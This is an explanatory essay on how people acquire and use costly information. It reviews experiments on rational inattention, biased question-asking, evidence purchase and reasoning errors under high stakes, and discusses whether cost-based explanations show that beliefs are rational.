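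The entropy cost also mispredicted how accuracy responds to rewards. Under that cost, the odds of being right are *e* raised to the power of the reward divided by λ. If the odds are about 2 to 1 at 5 points, they should be 2¹⁹ to 1, or about 500,000 to 1, at 95 points. The actual odds at 95 points were 3 to 1. Averages can mislead when people have different costs, but the individual results show the same pattern. Dean and Neligh compared each person's accuracy at pairs of rewards. In 66 of the 221 comparisons, accuracy rose significantly more slowly than the entropy cost predicts, and in 8 it rose too fast.

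The last experiment supported the objection that an entropy cost ignores how similar the states are. When 23 people judged whether more or fewer than half the balls were red, their accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points for each extra ball separating the true number from 50. Dean and Neligh therefore support the idea that people weigh the benefit of attention against its cost, but reject the most popular formula for that cost.

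### Asking only what the choice requires

People also choose which questions to ask. Novák and colleagues study a choice between a status quo of known value and a new policy of uncertain value. In their example, the new policy is worth 0 if the state is bad, 0.6 if it is medium and 1 if it is good. Alice and Bob both think the three states are equally likely, so the policy has an expected value of about 0.53 for each of them. They differ only in how much they value the status quo, which is worth 0.45 to Alice and 0.7 to Bob.

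Each can ask one yes-or-no question about the state. Alice wants the new policy unless the state is bad, so she asks whether it is bad. Bob wants the new policy only if the state is good, so he asks whether it is good. Suppose the state is medium, so both hear "no":

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the status quo | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Value of the new policy before asking | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| States still possible after the answer | medium, good | bad, medium |
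| Value of the new policy after the answer | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Probability of the true state, before and after | 0.33, 0.50 | 0.33, 0.50 |

They started with the same prior, and truthful answers moved them in opposite directions. Bob has moved away from the true value of 0.6.

Hart and Rinott's theorem about the true state still holds, because Alice and Bob both give the medium state a higher probability than before. But a valuation is an average over every state a person still considers possible, so it also depends on which false states she has ruled out. Bob has ruled out the good state but not the bad one, which lowers his average.

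The result also holds when Alice and Bob can buy any signal they like, not only answers to yes-or-no questions. If the entropy cost is 0.1 per unit and the state is medium, Alice's valuation averages 0.72 and Bob's averages 0.41. The average probability they give to the medium state rises from 0.33 to 0.42 for Alice and to 0.39 for Bob. Novák and colleagues prove that an agent's valuation moves away from the truth on average exactly when the true value lies between her prior valuation and the value of her status quo. Bob meets this condition because the true value, 0.6, lies between his prior valuation of 0.53 and his status quo's value of 0.7.

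Alice and Bob both choose correctly despite their inaccurate valuations, but reusing what they learned can harm them later. In another example, Alice learns only that a phone isn't bad, and she values it at 0.75 though it is worth 0.5. When a phone worth 0.7 appears, she prefers the first one even if she learns the new phone's exact value. Bob, who starts with a better phone, undervalues the first phone at 0.25 and correctly buys the second.

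Novák and colleagues tested this mechanism in a laboratory. Participants chose between a transparent box, holding a ball of known value, and an opaque box, holding a ball whose value depended on its color. The color was equally likely to be red, yellow or blue. Before choosing a box, each participant picked one of two advisors. Some advisors could recognize only one color. The "Red" advisor, for example, could say only whether the ball was red. The experimenters varied the value of the ball in the transparent box to change which colors were worth telling apart.

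Participants switched advisors as the theory predicts, and their beliefs polarized, but less than predicted. This was mainly because people preferred advisors whose reports were simple or could settle the matter for certain, even when another advisor was more useful. Neither attitudes to risk nor misjudged probabilities were enough to explain the shortfall. The experiment supports the claim that people ask about what matters for their decision. It doesn't test how much effort they would put into understanding the answer, because the advisors' reports were easy to read.

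### Too many draws and too few

Descamps, Massoni and Page (2019), in *Learning to hesitate*, set a task in which they could calculate how much information a person should buy. A computer chose at random between an urn with six white balls and four black ones and an urn with the reverse. A participant watched balls come out, one every two seconds, paid for each, and could guess the urn at any time. A correct guess was worth A$20. The 162 students each played 80 rounds at a single price per ball.

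The best rule is to stop when one color is far enough ahead, and the lead required depends on the price:

| Price of a ball | Balls drawn by the best rule | Balls drawn by participants | Lead required by the best rule | Average lead when participants stopped | Expected payoff from the best rule | Expected payoff of participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 19.1 | 9.4 | 5 | 2.9 | $15.65 | $13.61 |
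| $0.50 | 3.8 | 6.6 | 2 | 2.3 | $11.42 | $10.15 |
| $1.00 | 1 | 4.2 | 1 | 1.7 | $10.47 | $7.96 |

Participants bought fewer balls when balls cost more, as any cost account predicts. But between the lowest price and the highest, their purchases fell by a little more than half, when they should have fallen by 95%. People bought too little information when it was cheap and too much when it was expensive. (The shortfall at the lowest price is slightly larger than the table shows, because waiting for a lead of six would have earned about 12 cents more per round than stopping at five.)

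Time, which the table leaves out, may explain the cheap case. Drawing 19 balls a round instead of 9 would have taken a participant about 26 more minutes over the 80 rounds. Only one round counted for payment, so the extra draws would have earned her about $2 on average. If stopping early let her finish sooner, it made sense to do so if she valued her time at more than about $5 an hour.

No such cost can explain the expensive case, where participants gave up both money and time. Someone who wanted to be right in every round for its own sake might buy more than one ball at $1, but participants at the two higher prices moved closer to the best rule with practice, which suggests their early purchases were mistakes. Participants at the lowest price didn't change their behavior.

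In the 2019 version, Descamps and colleagues favor confirmation bias as the explanation. They suppose that people give extra weight to each ball that agrees with the urn they think is more likely, counting it on average as nearly two. Such a person overrates the next ball when she has seen only a few, so she buys too many at high prices. At low prices she becomes sure too soon and stops buying. Neither attitudes to risk, dislike of losses nor shortsighted planning explained both the overbuying and the early stopping.

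The published version, by Descamps, Massoni and Page (2021), gives a different explanation, Fechner errors, which are random errors in comparing the values of two options, here stopping and continuing. Random errors can produce a systematic pattern because they can push in only one direction at each extreme. Someone who should stop after one ball can err only by drawing more, while someone who should draw about 19 has many chances to stop too early. If she had a 5% chance of stopping by mistake after each ball, she would have a 60% chance of stopping before the 19th. So a group of people can buy too little evidence, and end up less sure than they should be, without favoring either answer.

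Coffman, Kostyshak and Saygin (2025), in *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions*, made information quick to get. Online participants guessed whether job candidates had scored in the top half on a math and science test. Each participant knew the share of men and the share of women in her pool who had done so, and each share was either 40% or 60%. She could buy up to five signals about a candidate for 5 cents each, and each signal was right 75% of the time. A correct guess paid $7 and a wrong one paid 50 cents.

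An evaluator who bought nothing could expect to be right 60% of the time by relying on the candidate's group. One signal raised that to 75%, a gain worth about 98 cents. Coffman and colleagues calculate that a Bayesian would always buy at least three signals. Evaluators bought a median of two, and in nearly a quarter of cases they bought none.

The financial incentive was weak because only one evaluator in ten received a bonus, and it depended on only one of her five candidates. The first signal therefore raised her expected earnings by about 2 cents, which even a little effort could outweigh. Coffman and colleagues anticipated this and had evaluators do a short filler task for each signal they declined, which took about as long as viewing the signal would have. Evaluators in a second group, who had to view all five signals, finished sooner on average than those who could choose. So evaluators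 weren't saving time by skipping signals, although they may have found the filler task less tiring than thinking about a candidate.

Evaluators who could choose their signals misjudged 25% of candidates, while those who had to view all five misjudged 16%. Most of the errors involved candidates who were unusual for their group, such as strong candidates from the weaker group. This matches what Maćkowiak and colleagues call attention discrimination, except that these evaluators viewed fewer signals than was worthwhile at the stated prices.

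### What people think attention is worth

An agent like High stops reading at the right point only if she knows how much more reading would help her. In *Is Attention Produced Optimally?*, Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2023) tested whether people know something related, the value of tools that make attention easier. Halpern and Pass had argued that people would pay for such help even when it contains no new evidence.

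Suppose a reminder raises a person's chance of finishing a task by 29 percentage points. If the task pays a dollar more, the reminder should be worth about 29 cents more to her. Bronchetti and colleagues base their test on this increase because the price someone will pay for a reminder also reflects how annoying she finds reminders. The annoyance is the same whether the task pays $3 or $4, so it doesn't affect the increase.

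In one experiment, 2,306 online workers could earn a bonus of $3, $4, $11 or $12 by completing a survey that would open between two days and six weeks later. Three reminder emails raised completion by 29 percentage points at the low bonuses and by 16 points at the high ones, when people were more likely to remember anyway. Each extra dollar of bonus should therefore have raised the price they would pay for reminders by about 29 cents at the low bonuses and 16 cents at the high ones, but the price rose by only 7 cents and 2 cents. Bronchetti and colleagues estimate that people underrated the effect of reminders by 84%.

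Another experiment tested perception rather than memory. On each trial, 1,465 people judged whether most of the equations in an image, such as 10 + 12 = 23, were correct or incorrect. They could pay to make the task easier, either by cutting the number of equations from 100 to 10 or by making the majority more lopsided. Cutting the number of equations raised accuracy by 19 percentage points, and making the majority more lopsided raised it by 26. An extra dollar of reward should therefore have raised what people would pay for these changes by 19 and 26 cents, respectively. In the first round, it raised what they would pay by 10 cents for the shorter task and not at all for the more lopsided one.

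Practice didn't correct this. In the second round the increase was 3 cents for both versions. The fall was largest among people who had learned that they did at least as well on the long version as on the short one. They seem to have given too much weight to a few lucky results. In a field experiment with 1,373 college students and alumni taking an online coding course, a planning tool also seemed to be worth more to people than their use of it implied, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out that they were choosing well.

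These results only partly support the cost account. People wanted more help when more was at stake, as the account predicts, but they underestimated how much the help would do. That is a mental gap rather than a cost of using information, and people may underestimate the value of reading in the same way.

### Whether observers allow for incentives

Vaccari's outside observer overlooks the agent's reasons for not reading everything. Dasaratha and He (2026), in *Attention and Social Learning*, put people in a position much like the observer's. They first showed 600 online participants grids of 225 balls, 115 of one color and 110 of another, and asked which color was in the majority. Half earned $1.25 for each correct guess and half earned 5 cents. As in Dean and Neligh's experiments, anyone could find the right answer by counting. The better-paid group was right 69% of the time and the other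 group 63%.

A second group of 393 people, who had tried the task themselves, then estimated how accurate the first group had been at each level of pay. On average they guessed 60% for the better-paid participants and 57% for the others. Only 55% expected the better-paid participants to be more accurate, while 19% expected no difference and 25% expected them to be less accurate.

Dasaratha and He also showed people pairs of guesses about the same grid, one from a participant at each level of pay. When the two guesses disagreed, only 42% of people gave more weight to the better-paid participant's guess. Ignoring pay did little harm here, because a Bayesian who knew the true accuracies would have given that guess only a 57% chance of being right. It would do more harm if incentives affected accuracy more, as they might between a careful newspaper and a careless one.

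So people make part of the mistake that Vaccari attributes to the observer. Many neglect the effect of incentives on attention, even when they know exactly what those incentives were. But they don't assume that others took in all the evidence, which would have led them to predict 100% accuracy. They predicted lower accuracy than the participants achieved, so they underrated other people's attention. Such an observer would be less surprised than Vaccari's when someone misses half of an article.

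People who did better at the counting task were more likely to recognize that pay mattered, but people who spent longer on it were not. Dasaratha and He therefore suspect a difference in ability rather than effort.

In a further task, each person in the second group looked at a grid knowing that she would then see an earlier participant's guess about the same question. Someone who expects a less reliable guess should look at least as hard as someone who expects a more reliable one. But people paired with poorly paid participants spent slightly less time looking. Those people had themselves earned only 5 cents a guess in the two practice rounds, so they may have started the task less motivated, although it paid everyone the same.

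The same task tests a large family of attention costs, including the entropy cost, in which the cost depends on how far beliefs move on average. Under such costs, an agent who will see a peer's guess should either skip the grid and copy the peer, or look until she is surer than the peer and ignore him. If she stops anywhere in between, she will follow the peer whatever she saw, so the looking was wasted. But among people who had looked for at least ten seconds, 20% changed their minds when the peer disagreed. Dasaratha and He add that Tommaso Denti found violations of other predictions of this family in Dean and Neligh's data. Dasaratha and He's results count against the assumption that people can shape their signals however they like, though they don't rule out costly attention in general.

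### Evidence that is already on the screen

When a screen shows everything relevant in two or three lines, the only effort left is reasoning, as it was for the students in the 1979 death penalty experiment. The newer experiments combine gathering information and reasoning to different degrees. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, studied reasoning almost exclusively.

| Experiment | What participants had to find out | What they had to work out from information given |
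|---|---|---|
| Dean and Neligh | how many balls were red | how to combine that with the stated odds |
| Novák and colleagues | which states were possible, by choosing an advisor | what the advisor's answer implied |
| Descamps and colleagues | which urn it was, by paying for balls | what the balls drawn so far implied |
| Coffman and colleagues | how good a candidate was, if they could choose their signals | what the group's record and the signals implied |
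| Bronchetti and colleagues | which equations were correct, in one experiment | how much an aid would help |
| Dasaratha and He | which color was in the majority | how accurate other people had been |
| Enke and colleagues | nothing, except in a card puzzle | everything else |

Coffman and colleagues had a second group of evaluators view all five signals, and this group misjudged 16% of candidates. A Bayesian with the same signals would have misjudged about 10%. Evaluators who could choose their signals misjudged 25%. About 9 points of that came with the freedom to skip signals, about 6 came from poor use of the signals, and the remaining 10 were unavoidable.

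Evaluators' poor use of the information was biased, not merely careless. Suppose 60% of the men in a pool scored in the top half. Before seeing a man's signals, an evaluator should put his chance of having done so at 60%, whatever the women's share. But evaluators rated such men higher when only 40% of the women had scored in the top half than when 60% had. They also stayed more optimistic about the men after the same unfavorable signal. Women benefited in the same way when they were the stronger group. Coffman and colleagues attribute this to stereotyping, in which comparing two groups leads people to exaggerate the difference between them.

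This bias also affected how much people chose to learn. Evaluators whose first impressions were most distorted by the contrast were the least likely to buy any signals. They may have chosen sensibly given a mistaken belief, like Maćkowiak and colleagues' employer with a false prior.

Enke and colleagues tested whether four well-known reasoning errors disappear when enough money is at stake, using 1,236 university students in Nairobi. One was base-rate neglect. For example, suppose 1% of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer, and a test detects 80% of cancers but also gives a positive result for 9.6% of women without cancer. By Bayes' rule, a woman with a positive result has a 7.8% chance of having cancer, but people typically give a much higher figure. Another error was anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates toward it. The students also took the Cognitive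 Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, the ball costs 5 cents, not 10.

The fourth was the Wason selection task, the only one in which participants looked for evidence. They saw four cards and a rule of the form "if P then Q", and had to turn over the cards that could show whether the rule was false. A card showing "not Q" can do so, because P may be on the other side. People often leave it unturned and turn over the card showing Q, which can't disprove the rule. Participants only had to choose a card to turn it over, so a cost of acquiring information can't explain why people leave the useful card unturned.

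Each student answered one kind of question for no reward, then another kind for a bonus of either $1.30 or $130. The larger bonus was more than a typical student's monthly income. Students tried harder for it, taking about 40% longer to answer than they did for the smaller bonus. But in five of the six versions of the tasks, their error rates did not fall by a statistically significant amount. Enke and colleagues can rule out improvements of more than 3 to 18 percentage points, depending on the task. Even for $130, between 40% and 90% of answers were wrong. Only scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test clearly improved, by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

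Enke and colleagues think that higher stakes make people rely less on their first intuition, and that this is enough to solve some puzzles. In others, they think, people don't know how to approach the problem and don't work it out with more time. Among students facing the same bonus, those who spent longer on a question did only slightly better. The large bonus also didn't make students more confident in their answers.

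Enke and colleagues asked 68 professional experimental economists and Harvard students trained in the field to predict the results. These experts expected performance to improve by 25% with ordinary pay instead of none, and by another 25% when the bonus rose a hundredfold. These gains mostly did not appear. Many of Dasaratha and He's participants made the opposite mistake and missed a real effect of pay.

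The cost account was supposed to show that people could have held more accurate beliefs and had good reason not to bother. That doesn't describe these students, who worked 40% longer for $130, a month's income, and still got the answer wrong. A defender of the account can say that the right answer was too costly for them to reach even for that much money, and Dean and Neligh's general model allows this because it lets the cost of some information be infinite. But an infinite cost is only another way of saying that someone can't do something.

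Dean and Neligh found little neglect of base rates, whereas Enke and colleagues found that it persisted even with a bonus worth a month's income, but the two tasks made different demands. Dean and Neligh's participants faced the same odds 50 times and chose between two guesses, so they did well enough if they leaned toward the likelier one. Enke and colleagues' students saw a problem once and had to give a number within 2 percentage points of the correct one to win the bonus. Even Dean and Neligh's participants came close to failing at the most extreme base rate, a prior of 0.85. Their guesses of the less likely state were right only 49% of the time, so they would have done as well by always guessing the likelier state.

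## Whether the cost explanation shows that people are rational

Suppose a cost of information fits someone's beliefs. It may seem to follow that she is rational. Take High again, who has a prior of 0.7 for A, sees a free part favoring A, and stops at 0.78 without reading the costly part, which favors B. The argument on her behalf goes like this:

1. Reading the costly part would have cost her something.
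2. She correctly weighed that cost against what reading was worth to her.
3. She updated correctly on what she did read.
4. Therefore she is not irrational.

Vaccari builds the three premises into the model, but a researcher has to check whether each one holds for a real person. The conclusion is also ambiguous, because "irrational" could describe how the person looks for evidence or what they believe.

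### What counts as a cost

Reading clearly takes time, but other proposed costs are harder to check. In *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds*, Hyland and Albarracin (2025) treat changing one's mind as a cost in itself. It takes mental effort and can also be socially costly, as when a scientist retracts a favored hypothesis or a politician breaks with the party. They argue that confirmation bias and polarization are adaptive responses to such costs.

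Their agent takes in the evidence and then, in effect, chooses what to believe. With two states, she picks the probability *q* for A that maximizes

$$u\,q+\alpha\big[q\ln P(s\mid A)+(1-q)\ln P(s\mid B)\big]-\lambda\,D(q\,\|\,p)$$

The number *u* is how much she would like to believe A, for comfort or for acceptance by her friends. The term with α rewards beliefs that fit the evidence *s*. The last term is the cost of moving from her prior *p*, measured with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, *D*, which is zero if she stays at her prior and grows as she moves away from it.

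Hyland and Albarracin explore the model by simulation, but in this simple case the best belief has an exact formula:

$$\frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\left(\frac{P(s\mid A)}{P(s\mid B)}\right)^{\alpha/\lambda}\times e^{u/\lambda}$$

If α equals λ and *u* is zero, this is Bayes' rule. Otherwise the agent can give the evidence too much or too little weight, and she can multiply her odds by a constant that favors the answer she would like.

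Suppose High reads both parts of her evidence, which should lower her probability of A from 0.70 to 0.47. If she has no wish to believe either answer but λ is twice α, she underreacts and moves only to 0.59. Raising the cost further keeps her closer to 0.70, but it never makes her surer of A than she was at the start.

She needs a wish to believe A for that. If α equals λ and the wish multiplies her odds by 4, she ends at 0.78 after reading everything, exactly where Vaccari's High ends without reading the costly part. A cost of reading or thinking could not explain why some students reported moving toward the death penalty after a study against it, but a strong enough wish can. If a supporter with a prior of 0.7 reads a contrary study that is right 80% of the time, she should fall to 0.37. If her wish multiplies her odds by 5, she rises to 0.74 instead.

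Hyland and Albarracin's simulation of polarization also depends on what the agents want to believe. Two agents start with the same prior and see the same evidence, but want to believe opposite answers. Their beliefs end far apart when the cost of changing one's mind is low, and come together as it rises. In another simulation, an agent who wants to believe A chooses between strong evidence for A and evidence against A that would change her beliefs less. When the cost of changing her mind is high enough, she chooses the evidence against A.

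The cost of changing one's mind explains underreaction, and the wish explains the rest of the bias. Psychologists call reasoning toward a conclusion one wants motivated reasoning. Modeling it as optimization doesn't make the resulting beliefs accurate. When Vaccari's High stops at 78% confidence in A, she is right 78% of the time. The wishful High is also 78% sure of A, but A is true in only 47% of cases with the evidence she has seen, so she guesses A when B is more likely.

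The formula can also fit any final belief strictly between 0 and 1, because for any prior and any evidence, some value of *u* makes that belief the best one. If a researcher may choose *u* after seeing the belief, no single such belief could count against the theory.

### Keeping costs testable

The theory becomes testable if the same numbers have to fit many of a person's beliefs. The formula implies that the logarithm of her odds changes in a straight line with the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Her beliefs after two pieces of evidence of different strength would determine the line, and her belief after a third could refute the formula. The formula also makes the strange prediction that if High's wish multiplies her odds by 4, an article with no bearing on the question should take her from 0.70 to 0.90. An experimenter could easily test this. Hyland and Albarracin say that the framework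 still needs empirical tests.

*Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction* gives an example of a cost of changing beliefs that leads to definite predictions. The researchers assumed that updating takes mental effort, so people's beliefs stop short of the Bayesian posterior. They asked people to predict the next item in sequences of two stimuli, and varied the probability of one stimulus from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. Their models predict how often people should choose each stimulus and how the last few stimuli should affect their choices, and these patterns differ with the kind of cost assumed. People's predictions did depend on recent stimuli, sometimes shifting toward them and sometimes away.

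A researcher can also measure a cost separately from the belief it is supposed to explain. Fees and reading times are easy to record, and the unpleasantness of information can be measured to some extent. In *Individual differences in information-seeking*, people rated how useful information would be for their decisions, how it would make them feel, and how much it would help them understand things they care about. These ratings were related to whether they chose to receive the information. If High says that she would not mind learning that B is true, a researcher can't explain her belief by her dread of finding out.

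As with conformity, a researcher can test for social costs by asking people in private. If High says she believes A, but only out of fear of her friends' reaction, her private answers should differ from her public ones.

Even a real social cost may be smaller than people think. Hyland and Albarracin cite studies in which American partisans overestimated the backlash they would get from their own side for dissenting, by an average of 0.87 standard deviations. Someone who keeps a false belief for fear of a punishment that wouldn't come has misjudged the cost.

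### Frictions and mental gaps

Handel and Schwartzstein (2018), in *Frictions or Mental Gaps*, draw this distinction between frictions and mental gaps. A friction is a real cost of using information, such as search time or the trouble of switching. A mental gap is a mistaken view of the problem, or a failure to have its important features in mind. Someone facing a friction skips information because it costs more than it is worth, while someone with a mental gap skips it because she misjudges its cost or worth, or because it never occurs to her to look. They find that most highly cited research on consumers who ignore useful information either assumes one mechanism or lumps several together.

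Low's case shows why the difference matters. Her prior on A is 0.3, and after a free part favoring A her belief rises to 0.39. Reading the costly part, which is right 80% of the time, is then worth 0.19 to her. Suppose she stops without reading it. If she is busy and reading costs her 0.25, she faces a friction and is right to stop. If reading costs her 0.10 but she wrongly thinks the costly part is right only 60% of the time, like the free part, she has a mental gap. She believes that reading could not change her guess, so she stops and gives up 0.09.

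The table shows how much she would gain under each explanation if something changed, compared with stopping:

| What changes | Low with a friction | Low with a mental gap |
|---|---|---|
| She learns that the costly part is right 80% of the time | 0 (still stops) | 0.09 (reads) |
| Reading becomes half as costly | 0.07 (reads) | 0 (still stops) |
| A correct guess pays twice as much | 0.13 (reads) | 0 (still stops) |
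| A rule forces her to read | −0.06 | 0.09 |
| Someone who has read everything guesses for her | 0.19 | 0.19 |

An observer who saw only that Low had stopped would not know whether to give her a clearer article or tell her that the one she had was reliable. The wrong remedy would be useless, and forcing her to read might make her worse off.

The last row illustrates a point Handel and Schwartzstein make about policy. Some policies steer people strongly toward a better option, for example through regulation or defaults. To evaluate these, a researcher mainly needs to know which option is better, and can often ignore why people failed to choose it. Other policies try to remove a particular friction or mental gap and then leave people to choose. A researcher can't predict the effects of these policies without knowing the mechanism behind people's choices.

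The first three rows also suggest a way to tell the explanations apart, but the test is less conclusive for milder mistakes. If Low thought the costly part was right 65% of the time, she would value reading at 0.04 and would start reading once the stakes tripled. So a person who responds to stakes may still have a mental gap. Researchers have to check whether the person responds by the right amount, as Bronchetti and colleagues did when they found that people underrated reminders.

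Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein, in *Learning Through Noticing*, describe what looks like a mental gap among seaweed farmers, who have plenty of experience and a living at stake. The farmers in the study paid no attention to the size of the cuttings they planted and did not know what it was. Field trials showed that size was one of the things they were getting wrong. Blattman, in *Seaweed farming may seem obscure*, quotes the finding that giving farmers access to the trial data did not change what they did. They changed only after they received summaries that pointed out what they had overlooked.

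A summary also takes less effort to read than raw data, as a defender of frictions could point out, but that doesn't explain why the farmers had not noticed the size of their own cuttings, which they handled constantly. Looking would have taken very little effort, and they apparently didn't think the size mattered.

Ignoring frictions can cause mistakes too, such as making people look much more afraid of risk than they are. The Incidental Economist's *Health insurance for 'humans'* quotes a study of how people choose health plans. When the researchers assumed that people chose freely among plans they understood, they estimated that the average person would risk losing at most $367 for an equal chance of winning $1,000. The estimate rose to $812 when they allowed for inertia, and to $913 when they allowed for all the frictions they had measured.

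### Deciding how to decide

Even without a mental gap, High has to work out what she would believe after each possible result, and how likely each result is, to find that reading the costly part is worth 0.02. If she simply read it, she would have to update only once. So if thinking is what takes effort for her, deciding whether to read may take more effort than reading. She could first decide whether that decision is worth the effort, but this would take effort too, and so on without end. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) adds that the problem usually gets harder at each level.

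This regress is a problem for any model in which people choose the best way to cope with their limits. If finding the best action is too hard for a person, why assume that she can find the best procedure for choosing one? The statistician Leonard Savage raised this difficulty in 1967, when he asked whether decision theory could take account of the cost of thinking, "or would that entail paradox?"

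Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, showed that deciding how to decide need not lead to an endless regress. In one example, an agent can take $100 or a prize that pays nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. She can see the number but doesn't know whether it is prime. She could try to compute the answer, or buy a book of algorithms first, but she is unsure how well either would work. An economist who models her has to add these options to her list, then her uncertainty about them, then the ways she could reduce that uncertainty, and so on. Lipman proved that this process always reaches a stopping point, although it may take more than an ordinary infinite sequence of steps. At that point the list contains every way she has of resolving every doubt it raises, so she can pick the option that seems best to her without first deciding how to choose.

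The economist goes through these steps, so the agent doesn't have to. But the proof doesn't show how to construct the list, and "best" now means what seems best to the agent, whose perception Lipman says may be seriously flawed. Low also chooses what seems best to her when she skips the costly part because she thinks it unreliable. Lipman's theorem therefore frees these models from contradiction, but it doesn't support the premise that people weigh costs correctly.

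Halpern and Pass allow for the same kind of error. Their agent can be wrong about how long an algorithm will take or whether its answer is correct, and she can even assign some probability to a prime number not being prime. If such an agent still counts as optimizing, then the claim that people optimize rules out very little.

Defenders of the cost explanation usually reply that people learn when to stop thinking from experience, or that evolution has built it into them, so they don't have to calculate it. Learning is possible in principle. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes thinking as a series of steps, after each of which an agent can compute further or stop and act. She receives the reward from her decision minus the cost of the computing, so she could improve her stopping rule by trial and error without reasoning about the rule itself.

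But learning from experience takes a lot of experience. Suppose High doesn't know what the costly part is worth, so every time the free part favors A, she reads the costly part and checks whether it improved her guess. It would change her guess one time in three, and the change would be only slightly more likely to help than to hurt. She would have to read about 220 articles before she could be reasonably confident that reading was worth less than the 0.1 it cost. She would also have to find out the right answer each time. A radiologist may get that feedback, but someone who reads about the death penalty doesn't. If she instead skips the costly part whenever the free part favors A, she learns nothing about what she is missing.

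The evolutionary reply has a similar gap. As *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024) explains it, the reply is that natural selection favors good ways of reaching decisions as well as good decisions, so people's ways of thinking should be close to the best available. But the paper also notes that researchers typically describe the best solution and neglect how evolution, development or the agent herself would arrive at it.

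Computer scientists have shown that it is hard to work out the best use of limited resources. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* considers an agent who can take only a limited number of steps to find out which state is true. Choosing the best steps is NP-hard even in a restricted version of the problem, so no known method solves it quickly in every case. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* proves that evolving minds that make the best use of limited resources is also an intractable problem.

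These results concern finding the best rule in every case. Evolution or practice may still find a rule that works well enough, and the paper that proved the NP-hardness result says it is not an argument against reasoning about reasoning and suggests looking for fast approximations. But then the claim that she weighed the cost correctly is reduced to the weaker claim that her habit works tolerably well in the conditions where she acquired it. A habit of trusting headlines that she formed by reading a careful newspaper may serve her badly on a website that chooses headlines to attract clicks.

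*On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) distinguishes two questions: how an agent with limited resources should depart from Bayes' rule, and whether any efficient procedure could get her to do so. Vaccari's model and rational inattention answer only the first question.

### Using what one has read

High also has to update correctly on what she reads, and the experimental evidence is strongest against this premise. Enke and colleagues gave people problems that included every number they needed, and found base-rate neglect even when a correct answer was worth more than a month's income.

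Enke (2024), in *The Cognitive Turn in Behavioral Economics*, gives a general account of why this happens. Standard models assume that people know how to get from their information and preferences to the best choice, but often they don't. A person may know exactly what she earns and what she wants, but have no idea how much more of her income to save when the interest rate rises from 0% to 4%. Enke argues that people simplify such problems in a few characteristic ways, such as responding too weakly to things that should matter or giving too much weight to whatever stands out.

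One could call these simplifications a response to the cost of thinking, and Enke describes them as ways of reducing the demands of processing information. But this would show that High is rational only if she allowed for their effects. A person who takes a rough shortcut should be less sure of her answer, and trusting it completely is a mistake however much effort she saved.

### Rational inquiry and rational belief

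The argument for High's rationality conflates two questions that the philosopher Thomas Kelly separates in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008). According to Kelly, how much effort to spend on a piece of evidence is a practical question, and the answer can depend on whether one has to leave to catch a flight. How confident to be in a claim is usually not a practical question, because it depends on how well one's evidence supports the claim. Having to catch a flight is a good reason to stop reading, but not to think that the unread pages would have supported one's view.

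The cost of reading can justify only High's decision to stop. Her belief of 0.78 is correct because she applied Bayes' rule to the free part, and it would be equally correct if she had stopped out of laziness. The decision to stop and the belief therefore have to be judged separately. Low with a mental gap was wrong to stop, but 0.39 is still the right belief given what she has read. Many of Coffman and colleagues' evaluators misjudged the candidates even when they had to view all five signals.

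The same reasoning counts against Hyland and Albarracin's agent even if her wish is a good one. If believing A would keep her friends, she has a practical reason to want that belief, but her friendships are not evidence for A.

Kelly discusses people who look harder at evidence against their views, and so find more of its flaws. He imagines two versions of Cebes, a character in Plato's *Phaedo* who is sure that humans don't have immortal souls. Socrates gives him an argument that they do. The first Cebes rejects the argument because he thinks its conclusion is false. The second suspects a hidden flaw, studies the argument more closely than he otherwise would have, and finds one. Kelly thinks only the second Cebes has a good reason to reject the argument. His prior view led him to look, but the flaw is just as real as if someone on the other side had found it.

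The dismissive Cebes is what Kelly calls a Kripkean dogmatist, after the philosopher Saul Kripke, who posed a puzzle about such reasoning. Kelly objects that this reasoning makes the order of the evidence matter too much. If a dogmatist with no opinion hears two equally reliable experts who disagree, she believes the first and dismisses the second. If she had heard them in reverse order, she would hold the opposite view on the same evidence.

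Kelly uses this objection against Lord, Ross and Lepper, who thought that people may reasonably give more weight to studies that fit their well-founded beliefs. Bayes' rule allows some of this. But a reader's reason for suspecting a contrary study has to come from evidence she had before reading either study, and she has to end with the same belief whichever she reads first. Someone who starts undecided, reads a study for A, and then uses it to discount an equally good study against A violates the rule.

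Halpern and Pass's agents don't necessarily fail Kelly's test just because the answer they settle on depends on which clues come first. Each agent stops at some point, so a different order gives it different evidence. Kelly accepts that chance can affect what evidence a person ends up with, and he doesn't think this makes her belief unreasonable.

Kelly compares people who look harder at contrary evidence to scientists, who spend far more effort on results that their accepted theories can't explain than on results that fit. This seems sensible for scientists. *Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021) takes Kelly to be committed to the claim that selective scrutiny is rational. Kelly is more cautious in his own paper, where he says that there is at least a real question to answer. In a later talk, *Belief Polarization, Group Polarization, and Bias*, he adds that members of a like-minded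 group may each have good practical reasons to pass up chances to exchange evidence with other groups, even though society would benefit from the exchange.

### Knowing about one's own uneven scrutiny

Kelly does think that people who learn about their uneven scrutiny should become less confident, because their evidence is probably skewed toward what they already believed. Those who don't know may still be reasonable. Kelly compares them to someone who hears about a man called Leopold only from a friend, who passes on everything bad about him and holds back everything good. She is reasonable to think badly of Leopold until she finds out what her friend is doing.

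High knows her own habits perfectly well. She stops after agreement and reads on after contradiction. Yet she doesn't have to lower her confidence. When the free part favors A, she always stops, whatever the unread part contains. The likelihood ratio for "the free part favored A and I stopped" is therefore

$$\frac{P(\text{favors A, stops}\mid A)}{P(\text{favors A, stops}\mid B)}=\frac{0.6\times 1}{0.4\times 1}=1.5$$

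This is the same ratio as for the free part alone, and she has already used it, so she learns nothing more from having stopped.

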